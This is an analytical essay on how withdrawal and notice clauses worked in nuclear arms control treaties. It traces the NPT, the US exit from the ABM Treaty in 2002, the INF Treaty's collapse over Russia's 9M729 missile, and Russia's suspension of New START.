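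The United States had to reassure its allies about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Italy and West Germany did not want to renounce nuclear weapons forever while others kept them, and they feared that NATO might dissolve and leave them unprotected. Secretary of State Dean Rusk mentioned the end of NATO and the outbreak of war as events that could justify withdrawal. The vague wording of the withdrawal clause helped because each government could interpret it to cover the events it feared most. The drafters also gave the treaty an initial term of 25 years, after which the parties would decide how long to extend it.

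Shaker called the two additions a "brake on hasty withdrawal action" that left the basic right to withdraw intact. The notice period remained at three months, and he recorded no notable objection to it. Nielsen and Simpson point out that nearly every case the negotiators discussed began with another state's conduct, such as a violation by another party or a threat from a state outside the treaty. The negotiators seem to have given little thought to a member that wanted to leave for other reasons.

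## The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty: a lawful exit with no breach alleged

In 2002 the United States became the first state to leave a major arms control treaty under the supreme-interests clause when it withdrew from the ABM Treaty. It wanted to build defences that the treaty did not allow. It did not accuse Russia of a violation, and Russia wanted to keep the treaty. Supporters and critics of the decision still disagree about whether it led Russia and China to build more weapons.

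### Why two rivals agreed to stay vulnerable

During the Cold War, each superpower deterred the other from a nuclear attack by being able to retaliate. The Congressional Research Service's *Ballistic Missile Defense and Offensive Arms Reductions* explains why missile defences could upset this balance. A country that could protect its cities might strike first, destroy most of its rival's missiles on the ground, and shoot down the few launched in reply. The rival would foresee this and build more missiles so that enough would survive and get through. If neither country had a serious defence, each could be confident of retaliating with a smaller force, so both could reduce their arsenals. The negotiators put a version of this argument in the treaty's preamble.

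The treaty banned any defence of a whole country against long-range missiles, and any "base" for such a defence. It allowed each side two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A protocol signed in 1974 reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, while the United States shut down its North Dakota site in 1976, after a few months of operation.

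Article V covered technology that neither side had yet deployed. According to the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's copy of the treaty, the parties could not "develop, test, or deploy" defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Article VI stopped them from upgrading other missiles and radars for missile defence, or testing them against long-range missiles. They could still do laboratory research and test fixed, land-based systems, with no more than 15 launchers at their test ranges. Because of these rules, a country that left the treaty would need years of testing before it could field a new kind of defence.

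Both sides tested these limits. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to destroy Soviet missiles in flight, partly from space. *Is that Legal?* (Penney, 2002) describes how the Reagan administration adopted a "broad" interpretation of the treaty in October 1985, which allowed the parties to test "exotic" technologies that had not existed in 1972. Every earlier administration had read the treaty more strictly, and Congress, the Soviet Union and NATO allies all objected. The Soviet Union broke the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Neither government withdrew from the treaty. In the late 1990s the United States and Russia discussed amendments that would have allowed a larger American defence, but could not agree.

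### The argument over testing

In a speech at the National Defense University on 1 May 2001, President George W. Bush said that the United States had to move beyond the treaty's constraints. His officials' account of what the treaty prevented them from doing changed within weeks. In June, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2001), missile defence officials told the Senate that they had planned no tests for the next year that would violate the treaty. In July, the administration said that its programme would conflict with the treaty in "months, not years".

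Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz named three activities that might conflict with the treaty: building five interceptor silos at Fort Greely in Alaska, using a ship's radar to track a long-range target, and combining missile defence radars with ordinary air defence radars in a test. The Arms Control Association's *Bush Team Unveils Missile Defense Plans; Democrats Upset* reports that he conceded lawyers could argue at length about Fort Greely. The treaty allowed new test sites, so the silos' legality might depend on whether the United States already intended to use them against a real attack.

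Many experts suspected that the Pentagon had added the activities to create a conflict with the treaty. The evidence for this is fairly good. Gronlund and Wright, in *The Alaska Test Bed Fallacy*, pointed out that the Pentagon did not plan to launch test missiles from Fort Greely, because flying them over land would break its own safety rules. Officials replied that the silos would let them check communications, practise maintenance and see how the fuel lasted in the Arctic. Gronlund and Wright answered that these were tasks for a site about to go into service, not for a research programme.

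The radar was an even weaker example. On 25 October, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld announced that the treaty had led the Pentagon to drop plans to track targets with radars on ships and in California. Boese, in *Pentagon Puts Off Missile Defense Testing, Citing ABM Treaty*, notes that the Pentagon had already postponed the main test for technical reasons. An earlier Pentagon report had also found that the ship-based radar could not support intercepts of long-range missiles.

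The treaty would eventually have blocked more important work. The administration wanted interceptors on ships and a laser on an aircraft, and Article V prohibited both as defences against long-range missiles. But Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, who ran the programme, did not expect a ship-based defence against such missiles before the end of the decade. In 2001 the United States could have kept testing for some time without leaving the treaty.

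American and Russian officials were meanwhile discussing the treaty's future. Putin later said that Russia had been ready to modify it, but that the Americans would only discuss ways "to jointly leave this treaty". According to Boese's *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty*, Rumsfeld confirmed that the United States had spent most of the year looking for a way to withdraw together. A joint exit would have spared the United States having to claim that its supreme interests were in jeopardy. It would also have ended all the treaty's limits, whereas an amendment would have kept some. Putin refused, and on 7 December 2001 Bush reportedly telephoned him to say that the United States would soon announce its withdrawal.

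### The notice

The United States gave formal notice to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine on 13 December 2001. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints the note. The note first describes the end of the Soviet Union and the new, cooperative relationship with Russia. It then cites as extraordinary events that various states and other groups had acquired or sought weapons of mass destruction since 1972, that some had shown they were prepared to use them against the United States, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. The note names none of these states and contains no complaint about anything Russia had done.

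The recent events referred to were plainly the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which the attackers used airliners. Putin called the American reasons unconvincing. He told the Financial Times that terrorists and "rogue states" did not have strategic missiles and probably never would. He was wrong about North Korea, which tested an intercontinental-range missile in 2017. Senator Joseph Biden doubted that the threats met the treaty's standard for withdrawal but admitted that the legal argument would have no practical effect on the president.

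Other governments did little to oppose the decision. In November the United Nations General Assembly had voted 82 to 5, with 62 abstentions, for a resolution supporting the treaty. After the announcement, China said only that its position was unchanged, and NATO defence ministers raised no objection at their meeting. One European diplomat told Boese that the allies were resigned to the decision but did not support its substance.

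### Six months of notice and two years of building

The United States prepared to build while the treaty was still in force.

| Date | Step | Time since notice |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2001 | A contractor starts clearing trees and digging wells at Fort Greely | 3½ months before |
| 13 December 2001 | The United States gives notice | None |
| 16 April 2002 | Boeing awards a contract for the silos | 4 months |
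| 13 June 2002 | The treaty ends | 6 months |
| 15 June 2002 | Officials hold a groundbreaking ceremony for the silos | 6 months |
| 22 July 2004 | Crews lower the first interceptor into a silo | 31 months |
| September 2004 | The system becomes operational | 33 months |

The silo contract was worth about $60 million, according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Test Site Contracts Awarded*. In May, Kadish told the Associated Press that work on the silos would start on 14 June, the first day after the treaty ended. He also planned to use a ship's radar in an intercept test that summer, a use the treaty had specifically prohibited (Burns 2002, *Work on missile defense silos will begin June 14*). The *Kucinich v. Bush* lawsuit did not interrupt any of this.

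In December 2002 Bush ordered the Pentagon to field a first missile defence by 2004. Lang (2016), in *SMDC History*, says the first interceptor was installed on 22 July 2004. The Pentagon still had to install more interceptors and connect them to radars and control centres before they could defend anyone. The National Guard, whose soldiers run the site, says the system began working that September.

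How soon the United States could resume a forbidden activity therefore depended on the activity. It could use a forbidden radar within weeks of leaving, but it needed more than two years after the treaty ended to field a handful of interceptors. The notice period added little to that, since construction began only about two months after the April 2002 start that the Pentagon had planned in the summer of 2001.

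A notice period longer than six months would not have helped Russia much, because it already had far more missiles than the planned American defence could stop, and its satellites could watch the construction in Alaska. If the defences had been more capable or quicker to build, six months might have been too short for Russia to respond.

### Russia's first response

Before the notice, Russian officials had warned that an American exit could bring down more than 30 other agreements, but Putin's response was mild. He called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia had long been able to get through missile defences (Putin, 2001, *Russian President Vladimir Putin’s response to the U.S. decision to withdraw from*). The White House welcomed his words the same day in its *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001).

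On 14 June 2002, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. The ratification law that Russia's parliament had passed two years earlier, quoted in Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000), listed an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty among the extraordinary events that would entitle Russia to leave START II. The law made the consequence of an American exit much clearer than the supreme-interests clause could by itself.

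It was a weak threat, though, because START II had never entered into force. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, considered the declaration more symbolic than substantive. The 1991 START treaty was in force, and the Soviet Union had said at signing that it would withdraw if the United States left the ABM Treaty. Russia stayed in START anyway. Leaving would have ended the limits on American missiles as well as its own.

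Russia also signed the Moscow Treaty with the United States during the notice period, on 24 May 2002. The two countries agreed to reduce their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each by the end of 2012. Bush had already promised the American cuts in November 2001, so they were not a concession he made in exchange for leaving the ABM Treaty.

Boese (2002), in *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted*, suggests that Russia showed restraint because Putin wanted better relations with the United States and his government doubted that a working defence would appear soon. Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov called the American defences "virtual" and saw no need for an immediate response. Six months earlier, Ivanov had been more worried about the precedent, asking why other countries should keep to an agreement if one did not.

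### The weapons that came later

Putin gave a very different account in March 2018. In an annual address, he announced several new strategic weapons and said that Russia had worked intensively on them since the American withdrawal. They included the Burevestnik, a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor, and the Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can carry a nuclear warhead. Liang and Karamitsu report that Russia tested both in October 2025. Putin said that the Burevestnik had flown for about 15 hours and covered 14,000 kilometres.

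*Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, rejects the idea that American defences were the root cause of these programmes. It contrasts the 2018 speech with Putin's statement in 2001 that the withdrawal was no threat. It also notes that reports of Burevestnik testing go back only to about 2016, fourteen years after the treaty ended. By then Russia had annexed Crimea, and relations with the United States had collapsed for reasons that had little to do with missile defence.

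Starchak (2026) writes in *Russia’s Latest Weapons Have Left Strategic Stability on the Brink of Collapse* that Putin had already warned in 2001 that Russia would develop nuclear weapons that did not fly on ballistic paths. The delay therefore does not show that Putin invented the connection later. Starchak describes a second motive, the American lead in accurate long-range conventional missiles. Russian planners came to fear that the United States could destroy much of their nuclear force with these missiles and then intercept what was left. Starchak calls this fear paranoid but thinks it shaped Russian policy.

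The design of the weapons supports his account. American interceptors in Alaska hit warheads in space, on paths that radars can predict. A low-flying cruise missile and an underwater drone both avoid those interceptors. Russia would have had less reason to put reactors in such weapons if it had expected American defences to stay small, so missile defence was probably one of several motives. The end of the treaty mattered because it removed the limit on the size of those defences.

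### Did leaving start an arms race?

Dodge (2020) makes the defenders' case in *Missile Defense Reckoning is Coming*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute. She argues that critics of missile defence have wrongly predicted arms races for sixty years. In 1972 they expected the Soviet Union to slow its build-up once both sides had limited their defences. Instead, its nuclear stockpile grew from about 15,000 weapons to more than 40,000 by the mid-1980s, while the American stockpile fell from about 28,000.

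These numbers disprove the most hopeful prediction of 1972. They are weaker evidence for Dodge's broader claim that American defences rarely drive other countries' decisions, because nobody knows how many weapons the Soviet Union would have built against a large American defence. Other changes were also under way, especially the spread of missiles with several warheads, which let both sides add warheads while keeping to limits on missiles. The stockpile totals also include thousands of short-range weapons unrelated to defences against long-range missiles.

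Dodge has better evidence from the decade after 2002. Some critics had predicted that Russia would abandon arms reductions, and two of them had called an American exit "a foreign policy disaster". A 2012 opinion article in The Washington Times remarked that "the sky didn't fall". Russia instead signed the Moscow Treaty, and in 2010 it agreed in New START to lower the limit on deployed warheads to 1,550.

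Critics can point to slower effects. START II would have required Russia to give up its land-based missiles with multiple warheads, but Russia kept them and began deploying a new type, the Yars, around 2010. The end of the ABM Treaty removed any remaining chance that the ban would take effect, though it was not the only obstacle to START II. Missile defence also made later negotiations harder. When Russia signed New START, it said it might withdraw if the United States expanded its defences enough to threaten Russian nuclear forces. The United States replied that this statement was not binding.

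The effect on China is harder to judge. In September 2001 Biden predicted that an American missile defence would lead China to expand its arsenal, and that India and Pakistan would follow. China then had only about twenty missiles that could reach the continental United States, so even a few dozen interceptors could weaken its deterrent. But its large expansion came too late to be a quick reaction to the American withdrawal in 2002. The Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and at more than 600 warheads by mid-2024. American defences may have contributed to this growth, but so did China's increasing wealth and its worsening relations with the United States.

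### What the United States got

By 2020 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to protect its territory from long-range missiles. Dodge points out that this was fewer than Russia had around Moscow. It was also fewer than the 100 the ABM Treaty had allowed at a single site. The treaty was an obstacle because the United States wanted to put interceptors in Alaska and use them to protect the whole country, not because of how many it wanted.

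An amendment could in principle have permitted this, and Putin said that he had been willing to negotiate changes. He might not have accepted a defence of the entire country, since the two governments had failed to agree on one in the 1990s. An amended treaty would probably also have kept some limit on sea-based and space-based defences, which the Bush administration wanted to be free to develop as well.

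It is uncertain how much protection the interceptors provide. They have hit their targets in slightly more than half of their intercept tests, which the Pentagon plans in advance. Defenders say that without them the United States would have had nothing to stop a North Korean missile. In May 2025 contractors were close to finishing another field of silos at Fort Greely, which would bring the base's total to 62 silos (KUAC's *Missile-defense base now has 62 silos* (2025)). Two military experts at the University of Alaska Fairbanks worried that hypersonic missiles, which can manoeuvre at very high speed, were already making the system obsolete.

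American plans have since become much larger. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered work on a new missile defence for the United States, now called Golden Dome, and in May he put its cost at about $175 billion. The plan includes interceptors in space and is meant to counter Russian and Chinese missiles as well as North Korean ones. The ABM Treaty would have banned even testing space-based interceptors, but it had ended more than twenty years earlier, so Trump did not have to give anyone notice.

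This change weakens one of the main assurances from 2001, when Secretary of State Colin Powell said that American defences were not directed at Russia or China. Dodge notes that every administration from 2001 to 2020 took a similar position, but these were statements of policy that a later president was free to change. In September 2025 Putin said that the space-based interceptors could undo Russia's efforts to preserve the nuclear balance, and that Russia would respond. The CSIS researchers answer that Golden Dome would protect only selected places and could not remove Russia's ability to retaliate. They also see the plan as a reaction to Russian aggression.

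New limits on missile defence look unlikely. Starchak wrote in January 2026 that Russia would demand concessions on American defences and conventional missiles in any future negotiations, and that he saw no sign the United States would make them. He added that Russia believed its new weapons had put it ahead, so it had little reason to give them up.

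## The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty: an exit after alleged cheating

The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, saying that Russia had been violating it for years. It had made no such accusation when it left the ABM Treaty. Both treaties required six months' notice, but the United States suspended the INF Treaty on the day it gave notice, and Russia did the same, so the ban bound neither country during the treaty's last six months.

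### A ban on one kind of missile

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 4,000 kilometres. It could reach most NATO countries from Soviet territory, but not the United States. European governments feared that an American president might not risk American cities to answer an attack on theirs. In 1979 NATO decided to put new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate. The first missiles arrived in late 1983, and the Soviet negotiators walked out. They returned in 1985, and Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987.

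The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. The ban covered ballistic missiles, which a rocket launches along an arc, and cruise missiles, which fly like aircraft. By the deadline of 1 June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which the Congressional Research Service counts 1,846 as Soviet and 846 as American. The treaty did not limit missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft, so both countries could keep building weapons that they might later adapt for use on land.

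Each country could inspect the other's declared missile sites at short notice and station inspectors outside one missile factory there. The ban had no end date, but according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, the right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001. After that, the two governments depended on satellites and other intelligence. Either could still call a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, a joint body for complaints, but the commission could not force either country to open a factory to inspectors.

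### The dispute over the 9M729

The treaty let the parties test missiles intended for ships or aircraft from land if they used a fixed launcher built only for testing. In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said that Russia had used this exception as cover. By his account, Russia first flew a new cruise missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which was legal for a naval missile. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher, which was legal for a short-range one. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile of the banned range.

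The United States noticed the tests in 2008 but for some time could not rule out that Russia was developing a naval missile. American officials told Congress of their concerns in 2011, raised them with Russia in May 2013, and published a finding in July 2014 that Russia had violated the treaty. Russia reportedly deployed the missile in December 2016. The United States disclosed the missile's Russian designation, 9M729, in late 2017.

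Russia at first denied that such a missile existed. After the United States published the missile's name, Russia acknowledged the 9M729 but said that its longest flight was less than 480 kilometres. It also made three accusations: that the target missiles the United States used in missile defence tests were intermediate-range missiles, that American armed drones counted as ground-launched cruise missiles, and that an American missile defence site in Romania had launchers that could fire cruise missiles. The United States denied all three.

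Russia's strongest complaint was about the site in Romania, which uses the Mk-41, a launcher that also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from American warships. The United States said that it had given Russia technical details showing that the Romanian launchers could not fire Tomahawks. It later built a ground-launched Tomahawk system around a variant of the Mk-41. Russia's worry was therefore reasonable, but the later system does not show that the launchers in Romania broke the treaty.

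Evidence from the war in Ukraine supports the American finding about the 9M729. In a Reuters report published by The Jerusalem Post (2026), Ukrainian prosecutors said that one of these missiles flew more than 1,200 kilometres on 5 October 2025 before it hit a house near Lviv, killing five people. Ukrainian officials and other sources counted 25 firings by that month, two of them in 2022. Jeffrey Lewis, a missile specialist at Middlebury College, said that photographs of debris appeared to show the 9M729, though Reuters could not verify where or when they were taken. The 2025 flight makes Russia's stated range of 480 kilometres very hard to believe, although it cannot prove what the missile could do in 2014.

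Russia could have left the treaty openly. Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, in 2007 that Russia wanted to withdraw so that it could deploy missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. That year the two governments invited other countries to join the ban, and none did. Russia then stayed in the treaty and, if Coats was right, continued a programme that it had begun by the mid-2000s. Cheating, unlike withdrawing, kept the United States bound by the ban and spared Russia the blame for ending a popular treaty. The right to withdraw does little to prevent violations when a government gains more by staying in and cheating.

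### The offers of January 2019

American and Russian officials met in Geneva on 15 January 2019 for a last attempt at a settlement. Russia reportedly offered to display the 9M729 and show that it could not reach the forbidden range. In exchange, Russia wanted the United States to show that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missiles, their launchers and the supporting equipment.

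Andrea Thompson, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said that looking at the missile would not reveal how far it could fly. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover before its fuel ran out, so inspectors would have needed to know how much fuel the missile held and how fast it burned that fuel. On 23 January Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and journalists, but NATO governments stayed away. Russia said the 9M729 was longer than the 9M728, a permitted missile, because it had a larger warhead and a new guidance system.

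The American position was sound on the technical question, but it left little to negotiate. Russia would have had to destroy a missile it insisted was legal, and would have received nothing in return on its complaint about the American launchers in Romania. A more thorough inspection, covering the missile's fuel tank and engine as well as those launchers, might have tested whether Russia was serious, but the United States was unwilling to bring its missile defence sites into the dispute.

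### China, which had never signed

President Donald Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. He cited Russia's violation and the fact that China, which had never been a party, was not bound by the ban. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019) records analysts' concern that China had deployed thousands of ground-launched missiles of the banned ranges, which threatened American forces and allies in Asia. China opposed making the treaty multilateral, which would have required it to give up most of that arsenal.

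Opponents of withdrawal replied that the United States could already threaten the same Chinese targets from ships and aircraft, and that it had little land within range of China for launchers. Supporters answered that mobile launchers on land were cheaper than ships and harder to destroy, and that American ships in the region already had too much to do.

The formal notice left China out. According to *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019), the United States said that extraordinary events "arising from Russia's continued noncompliance" had jeopardised its supreme interests. This was the easier case to make, because Russia had broken the treaty, which did not bind China. But leaving China out also made the American offer to stay in the treaty less convincing, because even if Russia had destroyed every 9M729, the United States would still have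 lacked the missiles that many of its officials wanted for Asia.

### From announcement to exit

Trump's announcement, made on the sidelines of a campaign rally, surprised allied governments. The United States planned to give formal notice on 4 December 2018, after a meeting of NATO foreign ministers. Chancellor Angela Merkel of Germany and other European leaders asked for more time to persuade Russia, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo instead gave Russia 60 days to comply. He promised that the United States would not test, produce or deploy any banned missile in that time.

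| Date | Step | Status of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2018 | Trump announces that the United States will leave | Binding |
| 4 December 2018 | Pompeo declares Russia in material breach and sets a 60-day deadline | Binding |
| 2 February 2019 | The United States suspends the treaty and gives six months' notice; Russia also suspends it | Suspended |
| 4 March 2019 | President Vladimir Putin signs a decree ending Russian participation | Suspended |
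| 2 August 2019 | The American withdrawal takes effect | Ended |
| 18 August 2019 | The United States tests a ground-launched cruise missile | Ended |

The 60 days did not change Russia's position, but they helped to unite NATO. In October its secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, had said only that a violation was the "most plausible assessment". In December NATO's foreign ministers strongly supported the finding of a material breach, and by February the alliance was blaming Russia alone for the treaty's collapse. That month Merkel told a conference that the treaty's end was "really bad news" but "unavoidable" after years of Russian violations.

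### What suspension did to the notice period

The United States had kept to the ABM Treaty until its notice period ended. On 2 February 2019 it gave notice under the INF Treaty's exit clause, but it also suspended its obligations immediately, citing Russia's material breach as a separate legal ground. Putin announced a matching suspension the same day. The ban therefore no longer restrained either country, although the treaty remained formally in force until August.

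The six months still gave Russia a deadline, because the United States said it would stay in the treaty if Russia destroyed the missiles. The two governments discussed the matter again in Geneva in July, but Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister, reported "no rapprochement". Russia had little reason to hurry, because it already had the missile and no longer considered itself bound not to build more.

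In practice the United States did not fly a banned missile before August. The Pentagon announced in March that it would first test one just after the withdrawal was complete. It may have waited for the sake of appearances, or because the missile was not ready. Either way, it was following its own schedule, which it could have changed without consulting anyone.

A party to almost any two-party treaty could use the same method. No court had ruled on the alleged breach when the suspension took effect, and none needed to. The American accusation was well founded, but a government with a weak one could follow the same steps and deny its rival the months of warning that the exit clause required. Negotiators who want a notice period to hold would need to state in the treaty what happens to that period when one party accuses another of cheating.

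### How quickly the missiles came back

The United States began to prepare well before it gave notice. In December 2017, on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, the Trump administration announced research on ground-launched missiles of the banned ranges. This was lawful because the treaty prohibited producing and flight-testing such missiles, but not studying them. In the defence act for fiscal year 2018, Congress required the Pentagon to set up a programme for a mobile cruise missile. While the treaty was still formally in force, the Pentagon asked for nearly $100 million for fiscal year 2020 to develop three missiles that would exceed the treaty's limits. The House of Representatives voted to remove the money, but the Senate supported the missiles.

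The United States carried out its first test sixteen days after the treaty ended. Bugos (2019) reports in *U.S. Completes INF Treaty Withdrawal* that the Pentagon fired a cruise missile from San Nicolas Island, off California, at a target more than 500 kilometres away. It could test so soon because the weapon was, by the Pentagon's own earlier description, essentially a naval Tomahawk in a container on a mobile launcher, and the treaty had never limited Tomahawks at sea. The United States had no existing ballistic missile it could adapt in the same way, and a new one would need at least five years to reach deployment.

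Deploying the cruise missile took much longer than testing it. Officials had thought it might be ready about 18 months after the test, but it also needed a host country. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019) found no country willing to host it in August 2019. Australia and South Korea said they were not considering hosting it, and Poland said any deployment in Europe would need the approval of all NATO members.

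The US Army took its Typhon launcher, which can fire Tomahawks, to the Philippines in April 2024, more than four and a half years after the treaty ended. Typhon units took part in exercises in Australia in July 2025, when the army first deployed its new hypersonic missile abroad. On 5 May 2026 the unit in the Philippines fired a Tomahawk at a target 600 kilometres away.

The United States planned to deploy missiles in Europe next. The White House's *Joint Statement from United States and Germany on Long-Range Fires Deployment* (2024) promised periodic deployments to Germany from 2026, as a step towards a permanent presence. The battalion was to have one battery with Typhon launchers and another with the hypersonic missile. According to the Polish research institute OSW (2026), its Tomahawks would have had a range of about 1,300 kilometres.

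The plan collapsed in May 2026, after Trump quarrelled with Chancellor Friedrich Merz over Merz's criticism of the American and Israeli war against Iran. *Intermediate-Range Missile Deployment in Doubt* (Liang, 2026) recounts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth decided not to send the battalion. Germany had asked to buy its own Tomahawks but was still waiting for American approval. EUISS, the European Union's security research institute, thought the decision might still be reversed. It pointed out that the battalion was meant to protect Europe while European countries acquired their own long-range weapons.

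### Russia's moratorium

In 2019 Putin announced a moratorium under which Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until the United States had done so there. NATO governments rejected the offer almost at once because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. By then the United States had told its allies that Russia had four battalions equipped with the missile.

Putin improved the offer in October 2020 by proposing that NATO inspectors verify that there were no 9M729 missiles in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, while Russian inspectors visited the American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland. By January 2022 the United States had said it was willing to discuss limits on these missiles, but it broke off the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

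Specialists disagree about whether the United States missed an opportunity. In The Moscow Times' *New Missile Crisis or No Real Change* (2025), the analyst Pavel Podvig argued that serious talks on the 2020 offer might even have averted the war. Dara Massicot, another analyst, replied that the Russian cruise missile had destroyed the treaty and that Russia was now blaming the West for the result. Averting the war is a lot to expect of an agreement on one class of missile. Podvig's narrower point, that NATO would have given up little by exchanging inspections, is stronger. The inspections would have covered the American launchers that the United States had refused to include in January 2019.

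The moratorium had no notice period, and Russia ended it on 4 August 2025, when the Foreign Ministry declared that the conditions for observing it had disappeared, according to TASS's *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium on deployment*. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, notes that the ministry cited the Typhon deployments in the Philippines and Australia. Russia had already been preparing. Three days before the declaration, Putin said that mass production of a new missile, the Oreshnik, had begun.

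The Oreshnik is a ballistic missile with several warheads. CSIS's *Oreshnik* cites American estimates that the missile's range is 3,500 to 5,470 kilometres, which would have put it within the INF ban. Russia fired it at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, the Lviv region in January 2026 and Bila Tserkva in May 2026. *Units of Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus* (Terajima, 2026) describes the damage from all three attacks as minimal.

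Russia announced in December 2025 that Oreshnik missiles were on duty in Belarus, which borders three NATO countries. In *Belarus Liable for Oreshnik but Lacks Control*, Taranov (2026) doubts that the deployment is as advanced as Russia suggests, because the January strike came from a stationary launcher in Russia and nobody has confirmed that the mobile version works. In September 2026 the head of Ukraine's military intelligence said that units of the Oreshnik brigade were in Belarus.

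### Whether leaving made things worse

Supporters of the withdrawal argued that the treaty had already failed, because by 2019 it restrained the United States but not Russia. Russia had spent five years denying a violation that it showed no sign of correcting. American sanctions on companies that worked on the missile and two meetings of the Special Verification Commission had not changed its position. Staying in could also have suggested to other governments that they could break a treaty without consequences. James Mattis, Trump's first defense secretary, warned in 2017 that tolerating the violation could damage every other arms control agreement.

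Opponents could answer that a treaty may restrain even a state that is cheating on it. While the INF Treaty was in force, Russia had to disguise its tests and keep the programme small enough to deny. Mattis himself had said that the 9M729 gave Russia no significant military advantage. Once the treaty was gone, Russia could test and deploy such missiles openly. It was much better prepared to do so than the United States, with the 9M729 in service and a half-finished ballistic missile, the RS-26, which was probably the basis for the Oreshnik. Because the treaty classed a ballistic missile by its longest test flight, a 2012 flight of about 5,800 kilometres had made the RS-26 a permitted long-range missile. Russia then tested it twice at about 2,000 kilometres.

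Russia's later actions give each side some support. Its 9M729 force seems to have grown slowly, from four battalions in 2019 to perhaps five by 2025, so the end of the treaty did not lead to a rapid buildup of the missile that had caused the dispute. The Oreshnik is better evidence for the opponents, because Russia could hardly have fired it in combat and put it into mass production while claiming to respect the ban. But the war in Ukraine probably contributed more to those steps than the treaty's end did, and a government willing to fight such a war might have abandoned the treaty anyway.

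The United States could also have suspended the treaty without withdrawing from it, and Congress had declared in 2018 that the country was legally entitled to do so. Suspension alone would have allowed the United States to build and test the same missiles, and Russia would probably still have suspended the treaty in reply. Withdrawal gave up the chance to revive the treaty later but made certain that the ban would not bind the United States again. That certainty mattered most to those who wanted missiles in Asia.

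In 2019, German Chancellor Angela Merkel complained that Washington and Moscow had cancelled a treaty "essentially designed for Europe" and left Europeans to deal with the consequences. Seven years later, the United States has missile launchers in the Philippines and has cancelled the unit it promised to Germany, while Russia says it has Oreshnik missiles in Belarus.

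## New START: suspension and expiry instead of withdrawal

The INF Treaty ended when the United States withdrew, but neither party withdrew from New START. Russia stopped carrying out most of the treaty in February 2023 without using the withdrawal clause. The treaty expired three years later because the two governments had not agreed on a replacement.

### Limits that satellites could not check

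New START set three limits, which both countries met by the deadline of 5 February 2018. Each could deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, with no more than 1,550 warheads on them. Each could also have no more than 800 missile launchers and bombers in total, including those not in use. According to the Arms Control Association, the limit of 800 was meant to prevent "break out", a sudden expansion by a country with many spare launchers. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage, so a country could take warheads off its missiles, store them and put them back later.

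Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, but they cannot show how many warheads a missile carries. The treaty therefore required the two countries to exchange detailed data twice a year and to notify each other when they moved a missile or changed its status. Each country could also conduct 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten could be at bases with deployed weapons, where the host declared the number of warheads on every missile at the base and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The two countries had conducted 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications by February 2023, according to the law journal article *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

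Article XIV of New START contained both the exit clause and the treaty's term (U.S. State Department, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, 2010). A party could withdraw on three months' notice under the usual supreme-interests clause. Otherwise the treaty would last ten years, and the parties could extend it once, by up to five years. They agreed on the full five years in February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired. A further extension would have required an amendment, ratified by the same procedure as the original treaty, which in the United States meant another two-thirds vote in the Senate.

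### What Russia stopped doing

Inspections had stopped well before the suspension, when the two countries agreed to halt them in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. When the United States asked to resume them in August 2022, Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt, arguing that American travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. In November Russia called off a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the joint body that handled disputes under the treaty. The US State Department reported in January 2023 that Russia had broken the treaty both by refusing inspections and by failing to hold the meeting.

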